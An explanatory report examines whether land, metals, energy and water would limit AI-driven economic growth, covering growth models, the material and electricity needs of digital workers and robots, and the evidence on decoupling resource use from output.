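# Would physical resources constrain economic growth driven by AI? Fixed and expandable resources in growth models

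## Why might AI speed up growth, and where do natural resources come in?

Economic growth is the rise in the amount of goods and services an economy produces. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts it at about 2% a year per person in the richest countries since 1900, and roughly 3% a year for the world. Some economists and AI researchers think AI could raise these rates tenfold. Their argument depends on digital labour, which is work that AI systems, including those that control robots, do in place of people. An economy can build computers and robots much faster than it can raise and train workers.

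One long-standing doubt is that physical resources may limit this growth. Data centres, robots and factories need land, energy and metals, and cheaper labour does not by itself increase the supply of these resources. The doubt derives from Thomas Malthus's worry that a growing population must share the same soil, except that the growing population now consists of machines.

### Production functions

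Economists usually approach the question with a production function, a rule that gives the output an economy can produce from the inputs it uses. A bakery turns ovens, bakers and flour into bread by means of recipes. For a whole economy the rule can take the form

Y = A·F(K, L, R)

where Y is output in a year, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, R is the natural resources that go into production, and A is the level of technology, which multiplies what the other inputs yield. F stands for the way the inputs combine. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, use this form with different letters. Many growth models leave R out altogether, which is convenient when labour is the scarce input and less so when it is not.

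F normally has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* gives the usual justification, which is copying. Someone who builds a second bakery identical to the first, with its own ovens, bakers and flour, will get twice the bread. But if they double the ovens and bakers and use the same amount of flour, they will get only a little more bread, perhaps by wasting less. Similarly, Eden and Kuruc point out that if people and capital double but natural resources don't, output will be less than double what it was.

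Unlike physical inputs, technology (A) doesn't have to be doubled to double output, because any number of bakeries can use the same recipe at once. If an economy doubles its physical inputs and also spends some of the extra output on research that raises A, output more than doubles.

How much a shortage of one input reduces output depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity because a cook who runs short of one can use the other in most recipes. Left and right shoes have an elasticity close to zero, so a shop with a thousand left shoes and ten right ones can sell only ten pairs. When the elasticity is above one, the plentiful input can replace the scarce one. When it is below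 one, output depends more and more on the scarcer input, and the owners of that input receive a growing share of total income. When it is exactly one, the Cobb–Douglas case, each input's share of income stays constant whatever the quantities.

### Why labour limits growth, and what digital labour changes

Capital is an accumulable input, which means its quantity grows when people invest output in it. Labour today is not accumulable, since a country can use its income to build more lorries but not to produce more drivers. According to Davidson, if the number of machines grows while the workforce and technology stay the same, workers eventually have as many machines as they can run, and another machine adds almost nothing to output.

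Measurements are consistent with this account. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States, all below one. Growth therefore relies on technology that makes each worker more productive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts this improvement at about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution.

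Davidson argues that for most of history, labour could accumulate because more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. In the historical series Davidson uses, growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The early figures are rough, and economists dispute how well any simple model fits them. From about 1880, richer families began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people, and growth stopped accelerating.

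Digital labour could restore the feedback loop, because output can buy more of it. A firm that wants another thousand digital workers buys chips, electricity and, for physical tasks, robots. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing needed to match one worker costs about $15,000, assuming the brain performs 10^15 calculations a second. At that price, with AI software as efficient as the brain, an economy that invests a fifth of its output in machines and AI would grow by 30% a year without technological progress. Growth that fast looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices if matching a worker takes ten times as much computation, and the estimate leaves out the cost of robots. The production function behind it also includes only labour and capital, so it shows what could happen when workers stop being scarce, but not what happens if ore or land becomes scarce instead.

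The extreme case is full automation, in which machines can do every task needed for production, including making more machines. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest version, output is proportional to the stock of machines. Suppose every $100 of machinery yields $50 of output a year, the owners put half of that into new machinery, and $5 worth wears out. The stock then grows by 20% every year, without any new inventions. If technology also improves, so that each machine can build more machines in a year, the growth rate itself rises.

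AI is some way from that. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, none of them physical work. The best agent matched the human professional on 2.5% of the projects. The company Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that its model of the same name did so on 41.3% by November 2026.

### What fast growth would mean

Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times recent rates. Erdil and Besiroglu add that output must exceed its highest earlier level by 30%, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. A quantity growing at a rate g per year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

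| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times today's |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |

The two middle rates come from *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, in which the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. Physical resources enter the argument because an economy 51 times as large, as in the last row, would need 51 times the copper, electricity and building land if it kept the same mix of goods and the same methods.

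Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows explosive growth, since automation removes labour as the bottleneck. But they think rates above 10% are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Their conditions for explosive growth include the absence of scarce physical inputs, of jobs too messy to automate, and of services that customers want from a human being. Any of these could limit growth in the same way. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on whatever is still scarce, which could be land or nursing, and its slow growth then weighs more heavily on total growth.

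### Three kinds of natural resource

"Natural resources" covers things that behave very differently. Eden and Kuruc sort them by what happens to them in use.

Burning oil, coal and gas uses them up, so in the very long run the amount available each year falls to zero. Production can still continue, because other sources of energy can replace fossil fuels, though perhaps less productively.

Timber and wild fish renew themselves, so an economy can harvest them indefinitely if it takes no more than grows back. The sustainable catch depends on the size of the fish stock, not on how many people want to eat the fish or how many robots are available to process them.

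Land, sunlight and some metals are not depleted by use, but they are available only in a limited quantity or at a limited rate. A field used this year is still there next year, and using solar power today does not reduce the supply tomorrow. Eden and Kuruc include lithium in this group because ordinary use does not destroy it and because, they argue, all the lithium worth extracting will eventually be in products and be recycled from old ones into new ones. They admit that perfect recycling is an idealisation. If a significant amount of a metal is lost each time it is recycled, it belongs in the same group as oil, which use depletes.

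This sorting describes what nature supplies, but not how far investment can expand it. An input is fixed if investment cannot increase its quantity, as with the Earth's land area. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is fixed, but the electricity people get from it depends on how many solar panels they build. The copper in the Earth's crust is also fixed, but the amount that people can mine profitably depends on prices, machinery and knowledge. Eden and Kuruc treat the long-run supply of resources as fixed, but they count only what is economically viable to use, and they note that for solar energy this amount depends on the level of technology. Economists can therefore model the same resource as a constant or as a supply that grows with investment, and a good part of the disagreement about AI and resources starts with that choice.

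Another number that recurs in the dispute is the natural resource share, the fraction of total income paid for the use of land, minerals, fuels and other natural inputs. Eden and Kuruc find that it is below 5% worldwide. In competitive markets, the share also measures how strongly output responds to resource use. With a share of 5%, using 1% more resources raises output by about 0.05%. This rule holds only for small changes, so it doesn't imply that an economy that lost all its farmland and fuel would be only 5% poorer.

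### The objection, the reply and three separate questions

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) raises the objection that AI will not create more land or natural resources, so scarcity and geography will still govern the production of energy and physical goods. Trammell and Korinek give the strongest version of this objection. If an input is in fixed supply and other inputs cannot easily replace it (an elasticity of substitution below one), even a fully automated economy is eventually constrained by it. Each new round of machines adds less output, and the share of income going to the owners of the fixed input rises towards 100%.

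Trammell and Korinek give reasons to think that a hard limit on natural resources is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. Resources receive a small share of income today, and that share is not rising appreciably. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. The rare-earth metals that electronics need occur at low concentrations throughout the crust, so people could keep extracting them given enough energy. Trammell and Korinek still think it optimistic to expect that resources won't slow growth at all.

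These arguments don't settle the question on their own. The low resource share comes from economies in which labour was the bottleneck, and Eden and Kuruc use it to reason about populations near those of recent history. An economy with fifty times the machinery would be well outside that experience, and if the elasticity is below one, the resource share would rise as the machinery accumulated. The objection, meanwhile, leaves the timing open. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that forecasts of explosive growth rest on a knife edge, because diminishing returns eventually set in if returns to accumulable inputs fall even slightly short of constant. That could happen after one doubling of output or after ten. Improving technology can make up part of the shortfall, and how much depends on how growth behaves when land stays fixed.

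It helps to take the dispute as three questions, because people often answer one and believe they have answered another.

Almost everyone agrees that output has a limit. Even Erdil and Besiroglu, who are sympathetic to the idea of explosive growth, grant that some resource constraint must eventually stop output from growing without bound.

Erdil and Besiroglu think the important question is how far the economy is from its resource limits. Considering only energy and land, they estimate that output could grow about a hundredfold, even if each unit of output kept requiring as much of both as it does now. That growth would take about 156 years at 3% a year, but under 18 years at 30%. Explosive growth could therefore reach the limit within two decades, which is still enough time for an enormous transformation.

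Even when ore and sunlight are plentiful, growth can be limited by how quickly an economy can open mines and build solar panels. Estimates of that speed depend on how long machinery takes to produce more machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to estimate that a fully automated economy focused on reproducing itself would double in about a year, with no other improvement in technology. Past growth has been much slower. The fastest case that Erdil and Besiroglu cite is China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year, with single years near 15%. Explosive growth would require industry worldwide to expand twice as fast as China did in its best years.

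## What materials, energy, water and land does digital labour use?

Digital workers run on chips, which need servers, data centres and a power supply. Each of these adds its own materials, and together they use most of the metal and nearly all of the water and land.

### The chip and the server

AI systems run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. In *From FLOPs to Footprints*, Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025) measured the elements in an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip from 2020, together with its circuit board and its heatsink, the metal block that carries heat away. They took the unit apart, ground up the pieces, burned off the plastic, dissolved the residue in acid and analysed the solution.

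The A100 held 1,374 grams of copper, 45.5 of iron, 20.3 of tin, 13.4 of silicon and 11.1 of nickel, out of about 1.5 kilograms in all. Nearly all the copper was in the heatsink, so most of the weight is for cooling. Silicon, the material of the circuits, made up less than 1% of the total. There was half a gram of silver and 0.04 grams of gold. The team detected 32 elements, but not gallium, germanium, tantalum or the rare earths, although it used one of the acid treatments specifically to pick up gallium and tantalum.

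*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) finds that the heatsink and circuit board account for almost all of the metal depletion from making a graphics card, while the processor and memory account for most of the carbon emissions. The chip itself seems to take little metal but a good deal of energy to make.

Falk and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, used up the equivalent of about 5,000 A100s if each lasts a year, and that these contain 7 tonnes of toxic elements. Almost all of that is copper, which they count as toxic because it can do harm when mines and waste dumps release it. The world's mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, or 7 tonnes about every ten seconds. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) gives a total of 0.3 kilograms for ten training runs of a family of small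 Portuguese language models.

These figures cover only the GPU. Falk and colleagues exclude metal lost in refining, the rest of the server, the networking and the cooling, and they expect that including this equipment would raise the total substantially. *Expert Assessment* (2025) lists about 0.3 grams of tantalum in the capacitors of an ordinary rack server. Data on the materials in AI data centres are still limited.

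### The data centre and its power supply

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts at 28,600 TWh. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world total. AI accounts for only part of this, since data centres also store photographs and stream films, but consumption at AI-focused centres rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centres overall.

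Data centres' electricity demand is very uneven geographically. They already use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity (Van de Graaf, 2025, *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*). Power use per server rack is also rising, and the IEA expects that by 2027 a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

Data centres use copper in power cables, switchgear, network cables and cooling pipes. The IEA (2025) estimates that the capacity added in 2030 will need up to 512,000 tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon, each up to 2% of world demand in 2024. It describes the public data on these quantities as very limited and often contradictory, so any figure for copper per megawatt is uncertain.

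The IEA's figures give a rough estimate of 48 tonnes of copper per megawatt of added data-centre demand. Growth in data centres' electricity use from 485 to 950 TWh over five years adds about 10,600 megawatts of round-the-clock demand each year, and the estimate is 512,000 tonnes of copper divided by that amount. The true figure is probably lower, because data centres have more capacity than they use on average and because more than a fifth of the five-year growth may come in 2030. A campus drawing a gigawatt would still hold tens of thousands of tonnes, which fits Van de Graaf's remark that a single large campus can contain nearly as much copper as a mid-size mine produces in a year.

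Power plants need copper too. A solar plant contains about 5.5 tonnes per megawatt of capacity, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Panels deliver perhaps a fifth of their rated power when averaged over day and night, so a megawatt of steady supply requires about 28 tonnes.

Almost all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, and the cheapest way to remove heat is to evaporate water. Both data centres and power plants do this, as Rosa and Sangiorgio (2026) explain in *A quarter of all data centres are now in water-stressed areas*. Estimates of water use therefore depend heavily on whether they include the power plants. The consultancy Rystad Energy, cited in Das's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030*, estimates data centres' own consumption at 222 billion litres in 2025 and 644 billion in 2030. A United Nations University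 study estimates the water used to produce their electricity at 9.3 trillion litres in 2030, according to Sustainability Online's *Data centres’ water footprint could match needs of 1.3 billion people*. The gap is similar in the United States, where Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) gives 17 to 19 billion gallons a year for the data centres and 211 billion for their electricity.

Even 9.3 trillion litres is only about 0.2% of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water that people withdraw each year. But water is expensive to move, so a world total is a poor guide to conditions on any particular river. Rosa and Sangiorgio mapped 9,347 data centres and found that one in four is in a region with at least one month of water scarcity a year, and 6% are in regions with nine months or more. Chip factories also use a lot of water. *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and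 Becker, 2025) cites one that can use 37 million litres of ultrapure water a day. A year at that rate would be about half of what Google's data centres consumed in 2023.

Land rarely determines where a data centre is built, according to Van de Graaf. A 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi covers 10 square miles. The power supply takes up far more land. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) reports the UN University study's projection that data centres' land footprint will exceed 14,500 square kilometres by 2030. That figure includes power generation and supply chains, according to UN India's *AI’s environmental costs threaten water, land and climate*.

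| Input | Data centres' use | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 485 TWh in 2025 | 1.7% of consumption |
| Copper | up to 512,000 tonnes in 2030 | up to 2% of 2024 demand |
| Silicon | up to 75,000 tonnes in 2030 | up to 2% of 2024 demand |
| Water, for electricity | 9.3 trillion litres in 2030 | about 0.2% of withdrawals |
| Land, with power supply | 14,500 km² in 2030 | about 0.01% of land area |

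### Metals by the tonne and metals by the gram

Copper, steel and aluminium are bulk materials, produced in millions of tonnes, and users can often substitute one for another. When copper becomes expensive, for example, buyers can switch to aluminium. Aluminium has 61% of copper's conductivity at the same thickness but weighs much less, and most overhead power lines already use it.

The hardware also contains other materials in gram quantities. Gallium is used in efficient power converters, germanium in optical fibre, and neodymium and dysprosium (two of the rare earths) in the magnets of fan motors and hard drives. Chip factories also use helium to cool silicon wafers during manufacture. Data centres account for a larger share of demand for these materials. The IEA estimates that the data centre capacity added in 2030 could need an amount of rare earths equal to over 3% of 2024 demand, and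 an amount of gallium equal to 11%.

Buyers who run short of these materials have fewer options. Some of the materials lack good substitutes, and many are by-products of other production. Gallium comes mainly from aluminium and zinc production, as the IEA notes, and a higher gallium price doesn't lead companies to open more aluminium refineries. Refining is also concentrated. China accounts for 95% of gallium refining, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). The country began to restrict gallium exports in 2023, and by December 2024 the price outside China had more than doubled.

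Most of the materials that digital labour needs are abundant in the Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts copper reserves (the known copper that miners can extract profitably today) at 980 million tonnes, about 1,900 times what data centres may need in 2030. Gallium is roughly as common in the Earth's crust as lead. But gallium, germanium and some of the rare earths are scarce in the sense that their supply comes from few places and responds slowly to price.

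Because servers contain so little of each trace metal, data-centre owners could also bear a high price for it. If tantalum cost as much as gold, the 0.3 grams in an ordinary server would cost less than $100, while an AI server costs about $275,000. Data-centre owners could outbid most other users of a trace metal, and at such prices it would be profitable to extract the metal from much poorer sources. That takes time, however, and until the new supply arrives, a shortage of even a gram can delay a server. The elasticity of substitution in the production function is therefore low in the short run and probably much higher in the long run.

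### One digital worker

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the power needed to replace one worker with AI. A server with eight Nvidia H100s, the successor to the A100, draws about 12 kilowatts and can do 30 × 10^15 calculations a second. The paper uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that 10^15 calculations a second are plausibly enough to match the human brain. People work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one takes an average of 0.23 × 10^15 calculations a second. One server would therefore do the work of about 130 people, using 92 watts for each, which is close to the power a human body gets from food.

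But Carlsmith's plausible range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 calculations a second. The table shows how the result changes across this range. Its last column is for a digital workforce as large as the human one, assumed to be 3.5 billion workers.

| Calculations per second to match a brain | Power per worker | Electricity per worker per year | Whole workforce, compared with world electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
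| 10^13 | 0.9 watts | 8 kWh | 0.1% |
| 10^15 | 92 watts | 810 kWh | 10% |
| 10^17 | 9,200 watts | 81,000 kWh | 10 times |

Estimates of digital labour's electricity demand range from a tiny fraction of current world generation to ten times current world generation.

The choice of hardware also matters, though less. The server speed used above assumes low-precision arithmetic and no wasted time. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts an H100 at about 10^15 calculations a second, roughly a quarter of the speed assumed above, and at that rate each worker needs about 340 watts. Falk and colleagues note that training runs typically reach only 20% to 60% of a chip's peak speed, which would raise the figure further. Newer chips use less power per worker. Nvidia lists its DGX B200, a later eight-GPU server, at 72 × 10^15 low-precision calculations a second and about 14 kilowatts,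 which works out to 45 watts per worker. The physical limit that *GATE* cites for chips of the present type would allow a worker to run on less than one watt, not counting cooling.

All these figures assume that AI needs as much computation as a brain, which it may not. Measured energy use avoids this assumption. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), charts simple text generation at a few tenths of a watt-hour per query and agentic queries, in which an AI system works through many steps by itself, at tens of watt-hours. The 92-watt worker uses about 400 watt-hours for each hour of human work it replaces, enough for nearly seven agentic queries at a fairly high 60 watt-hours each. The brain-based estimate is therefore about right if each query does nine minutes of a person's work. If each does an hour's work, the worker's average power falls to 14 watts.

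That comparison will soon be out of date. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while new uses such as video generation and agentic work can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. For current systems, ten to a few hundred watts per worker seems a fair guess, but the margin of error is wide because the number of queries that make up a job is unknown.

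The other inputs can be estimated from electricity use. A digital worker that draws 92 watts needs about 4.4 kilograms of copper in the data centre, at 48 tonnes per megawatt, and another 2.5 kilograms if solar panels supply the power. The GPUs account for under 100 grams of the copper, if an H100 contains about as much as an A100. At the ratios in the UN University study, the worker also uses 22 litres of water a day and 12 square metres of land, nearly all of it outside the data centre.

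People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use, which makes about 100 kilograms for each person alive. A digital worker with 7 kilograms would use much less than that. At the top of Carlsmith's range, it would need about 700 kilograms, and copper alone would be a serious expense.

### Adding a body

AI also needs a machine to do physical jobs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the example of a humanoid robot and assumes that it contains much the same materials as a car (steel, aluminium, copper, plastics and electronics). The robot draws about 1 kilowatt and replaces about four people, because it can work nearly around the clock. Its body therefore adds about 250 watts per worker, which on the central estimate is more than the 92 watts needed for computing.

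Material breakdowns for humanoid robots are hard to find. *AGILOped* (2025) describes a research robot the size of a six-year-old, built mainly from aluminium and plastics, which weighs 14.5 kilograms and has ten actuators, the motor units that move its joints. An adult-sized robot might weigh 70 kilograms, or less than 20 kilograms for each worker it replaces. An ordinary car weighs about as much as twenty such robots.

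The motors are the difficult part. The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium, and those that must work at high temperatures also contain dysprosium, which comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Designers can instead use ferrite magnets, which are made from iron oxide, but these store about a tenth of the magnetic energy, so the motors would be bulkier and heavier. This matters more for a robot, which has to carry its own motors, than for a cooling fan. However, much physical work doesn't need a humanoid robot. A self-driving lorry, for example, is largely an ordinary lorry with added sensors and computing.

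### Weightless or resource-hungry?

A single AI text query uses very little electricity. The IEA calculates that if simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume now. But the equipment that runs AI is heavy, and one server rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck.

Bhardwaj and colleagues, by contrast, use the framework of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that modelled a world economy running up against the planet's capacity, to argue that AI is on a similar course. Their evidence includes the 1.7 kilowatts per GPU that Meta's Llama 3.1 model used for power and cooling, the rise in water consumption at Google's data centres from 16 billion litres in 2021 to 28 billion in 2023, and a shortage of electricity for new sites.

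The evidence is sound, but it mostly concerns how fast total resource use is growing and doesn't show that AI uses a lot of resources for the work it does. At 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, an eight-GPU server would draw 13.6 kilowatts, only slightly more than the 12 kilowatts assumed in the estimate of 92 watts per digital worker. That worker uses 810 kilowatt-hours a year, about the energy in 90 litres of petrol, which many commuters burn in a couple of months getting to work. The electricity shortage depends on how quickly utilities can build, which is a separate question from how much power each task needs.

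However, a digital worker's consumption adds to human consumption, because a person whose job goes to an AI system still eats, heats a home and drives. There could also be many more digital workers than people. At 92 watts each, a little over four digital workers for every person on Earth would use as much electricity as the world does today.

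## Does a growing economy have to use more material and energy?

An economy can in principle grow without using more material, because gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, adds up the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, not their weight. Multiplying today's resource use by expected growth gives a sound forecast of future use only if each unit of output keeps requiring the same resources.

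Suppose a factory turns 100 tonnes of metal a year into 10,000 pumps of 10 kilograms each and sells them for $200 each, so its annual output is worth $2 million. Its engineers then learn to make an equally good pump from 8 kilograms of metal. The same 100 tonnes now yields 12,500 pumps, worth $2.5 million. Later they change the alloy so that the pumps last longer, and buyers will pay $300 for each one. Annual output is now worth $3.75 million, 88% more than at the start, and the factory still uses 100 tonnes of metal. Statisticians count the higher price as growth, not inflation, if it reflects better quality.

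Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for work on how ideas drive growth, described all growth as the result of people rearranging existing matter. They do this according to recipes, and they grow richer mainly by finding better ones. One of his examples was iron oxide, which cave painters used as a pigment and manufacturers later used to coat magnetic tape. The number of untried recipes is enormous. A chemist who picks ten of the roughly 100 elements has about 17 trillion combinations to choose from, before varying the proportions or the temperature.

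In the production function, better recipes raise A, the level of technology. Romer's argument shows that a finite stock of atoms doesn't by itself limit value, but not that people will find recipes that save material. The jet engine, for example, was a better recipe that greatly increased the use of fuel. Rearranging atoms also takes energy, and economists disagree about how far ideas can replace it.

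### What has happened since 1970

Decoupling means that output grows faster than resource use. It is relative if resource use still rises and absolute if resource use falls.

The world as a whole has managed only relative decoupling. Its use of materials (crops, timber, fuels, ores, sand and stone) rose from 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to 106 billion, according to the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024). World output grew about fivefold in that time, at 3% a year, so each unit of output now takes nearly 30% less material. This improvement averaged only 0.6% a year and was uneven. In *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use*, Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) describe relative decoupling after the 1970s, but report that from 2000 material use grew about as fast as GDP.

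The record is better for energy than for materials. Energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025 while world GDP grew by 3.1%, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. Energy use per unit of output fell by nearly 2%, the same as the average annual fall in the 2010s. But demand for electricity, the form of energy that digital labour needs, grew by about 3% in 2025, as fast as GDP. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6% for 2026. Electricity demand is growing this fast partly because drivers are switching from petrol to electricity.

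Some of the energy saving came from wasting less. Haberl and colleagues distinguish primary energy, such as the coal that enters a power station, from useful exergy, the part that does work as motion, heat or light. Primary energy use has decoupled from GDP largely to the extent that conversion has improved, while useful exergy has mostly kept pace with GDP. No machine can convert more than 100% of the energy it receives, so the savings from better conversion must eventually run out.

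The implications of past decoupling rates for explosive growth depend heavily on what drives decoupling. If efficiency improves simply as time passes, it would improve little during a short period of fast growth. If it improves because people do research and replace old equipment, AI could speed it up along with the rest of the economy. The table applies both assumptions to an economy that grows by 30% a year for 15 years and ends up 51 times as large. Its last row assumes that each doubling of output raises material use by 73% and energy use by 34%, as the figures above imply.

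| Resource use per unit of output | Materials used | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 51 times today's | 51 times today's |
| Falls at the past rate per year | 47 times | 38 times |
| Falls at the past rate per doubling of output | 22 times | 5 times |

We can't tell from the historical record which assumption is right, because the world economy has never grown at close to 30% a year. In every row, though, resource use rises several times over.

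### Counting what imports require

National figures often look better than the world's, partly because of trade. If Britain closes a steelworks and imports the steel instead, material use inside Britain falls, although British buyers use as much steel as before. A country's material footprint corrects for this by counting the raw materials used to produce everything that its households, firms and government buy for final use, wherever in the world those materials come from.

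The choice of method can reverse a finding about decoupling. Haberl and colleagues cite work by Moreau and colleagues that attributes the European Union's decoupling of energy use from output between 1990 and 2014 largely to the outsourcing of energy-intensive production. The review by Haberl and colleagues covers 835 articles and book chapters from 1972 to mid-2019. In these studies, material use often grew more slowly than output (relative decoupling), but it generally fell in absolute terms only during very slow growth or recession.

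Newer data are somewhat more favourable. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington, in *Evaluating decoupling Evidence* (2026), examined the material footprints of 105 countries from 1970 to 2022, looking for an income level beyond which the footprint per person fell as income rose. They found such a level in 25 countries, but only eight of these passed two further checks with more flexible curves: Bahrain, Benin, Britain, Cuba, Malta, Papua New Guinea, Portugal and South Africa.

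Better recipes don't seem to explain much of this list. Britain's decline followed the financial and housing crash of 2008, and Cuba's economy could grow through services while import restrictions held down its use of materials.

When the two researchers analysed all 105 countries together, the turning point disappeared. Material use per person rose by about 0.5% for each 1% rise in income, and slightly more steeply at higher incomes. They treat this as evidence against decoupling. It is evidence against absolute decoupling, but material use that grows about half as fast as income shows substantial relative decoupling.

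They also reconstructed Britain's footprint back to 1875. Material use rose almost in a straight line with income over that period, and the fitted curve doesn't peak until income reaches $126 million per person. They conclude that the recent fall is a temporary fluctuation. The long series is weak evidence for that, because only about eight of its annual observations lie beyond the possible turning point, which is too few to distinguish a temporary fall from a lasting one.

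Carbon dioxide emissions have decoupled from economic growth further than material use has, because a solar plant can replace a coal plant without any loss of electricity. The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026) reports an analysis of 113 countries by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank, which found more economies than ever growing while their emissions fell. Critics contest some of the cases. For example, the economist Timothée Parrique disputes the inclusion of Ireland, citing Irish researchers who found only intermittent decoupling there between 1995 and 2023. Even an economy with no emissions could still run short of materials such as copper.

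### Does efficiency reduce total use?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption. Better engines made steam power cheaper, so factories, mines and railways used far more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect.

Suppose a delivery firm buys vans that use half as much fuel per kilometre. If cheaper driving leads the firm to drive 20% further, its fuel use falls by 40% instead of 50%. If the firm drives three times as far, its fuel use rises by half. The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds to the lower cost. Households don't buy a second fridge because fridges have become more efficient, but demand for a new and versatile technology can grow enormously as it gets cheaper.

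AI computing looks more like steam power than like fridges. The IEA estimates that energy use per task falls tenfold each year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. Together, these figures imply that the centres did about fifteen times as much work as the year before. Some of the extra work went into agentic queries, which use roughly a hundred times as much energy as simple text queries, so average energy use per query can rise even as each kind of task takes less energy.

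Not all of this is rebound, because AI use would have grown even at constant cost as models improved and more companies adopted them. Nobody has measured how much of the growth came from falling costs. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that efforts to make computing more efficient do not translate into energy efficiency, noting that the maximum power draw of Nvidia's chips tripled within four years. But the newer chips do much more work per watt, so the claim holds for total energy use and not for energy per task.

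The totals are still modest on a world scale. Data centres of all kinds added about 70 TWh to electricity demand in 2025, roughly 9% of the world's growth in demand. In the United States, which has many of these data centres, they accounted for about half of the growth, according to the IEA.

Rebound makes efficiency less effective at cutting pollution. It is much less of a problem for growth, because resource use rebounds only when people produce and consume more. Rebound also requires a supply that can expand. If the electricity available to AI stopped growing, a tenfold gain in efficiency would lead to ten times as much work with the same amount of electricity.

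### Better ideas or more robots

AI could raise output by producing more science, software and services, or by building more factories and robots. The two routes need very different amounts of material.

In the panel's outlook, UNEP (the United Nations Environment Programme, which hosts the panel) estimates that food, transport, buildings and energy supply generate 37% of the world's value added (the income that production creates) but use 89 billion tonnes of materials, more than four-fifths of the total. The rest of the economy, including software, medicine, banking and clothing, generates the other 63% with less than a fifth of the materials. The first group therefore uses roughly nine times as much material per dollar of value added as the second.

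Suppose AI multiplies the output of the light group by ten and leaves the heavy group unchanged. World output rises to 6.7 times today's level and material use to about 2.5 times. If AI multiplies the heavy group by ten instead, output rises to 4.3 times today's level and material use to 8.5 times.

Science and software need little material, since an AI system that designs a better battery improves every battery made afterwards. The system needs chips and power, but on the central estimate a digital workforce as large as the human one would use only about 10% of the world's electricity. But robots that build robots need metal for every new machine. If the stock of machines grows by 20% a year, the steel and copper in it also grow by 20% a year, unless designers make the machines lighter.

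Growth through ideas may still come to require a lot of material and energy. As software and research become cheap, people may spend more of their income on heavy goods, such as bigger houses and more travel, and total growth would then depend on these goods. If people keep spending mostly on light goods, which use little material, the shift toward them stops reducing material use per unit of output once they make up nearly all of output. After that, material use grows in step with output again, unless light goods keep needing less material. Research on the heavy sectors would probably help most, for example on buildings that need less concrete.

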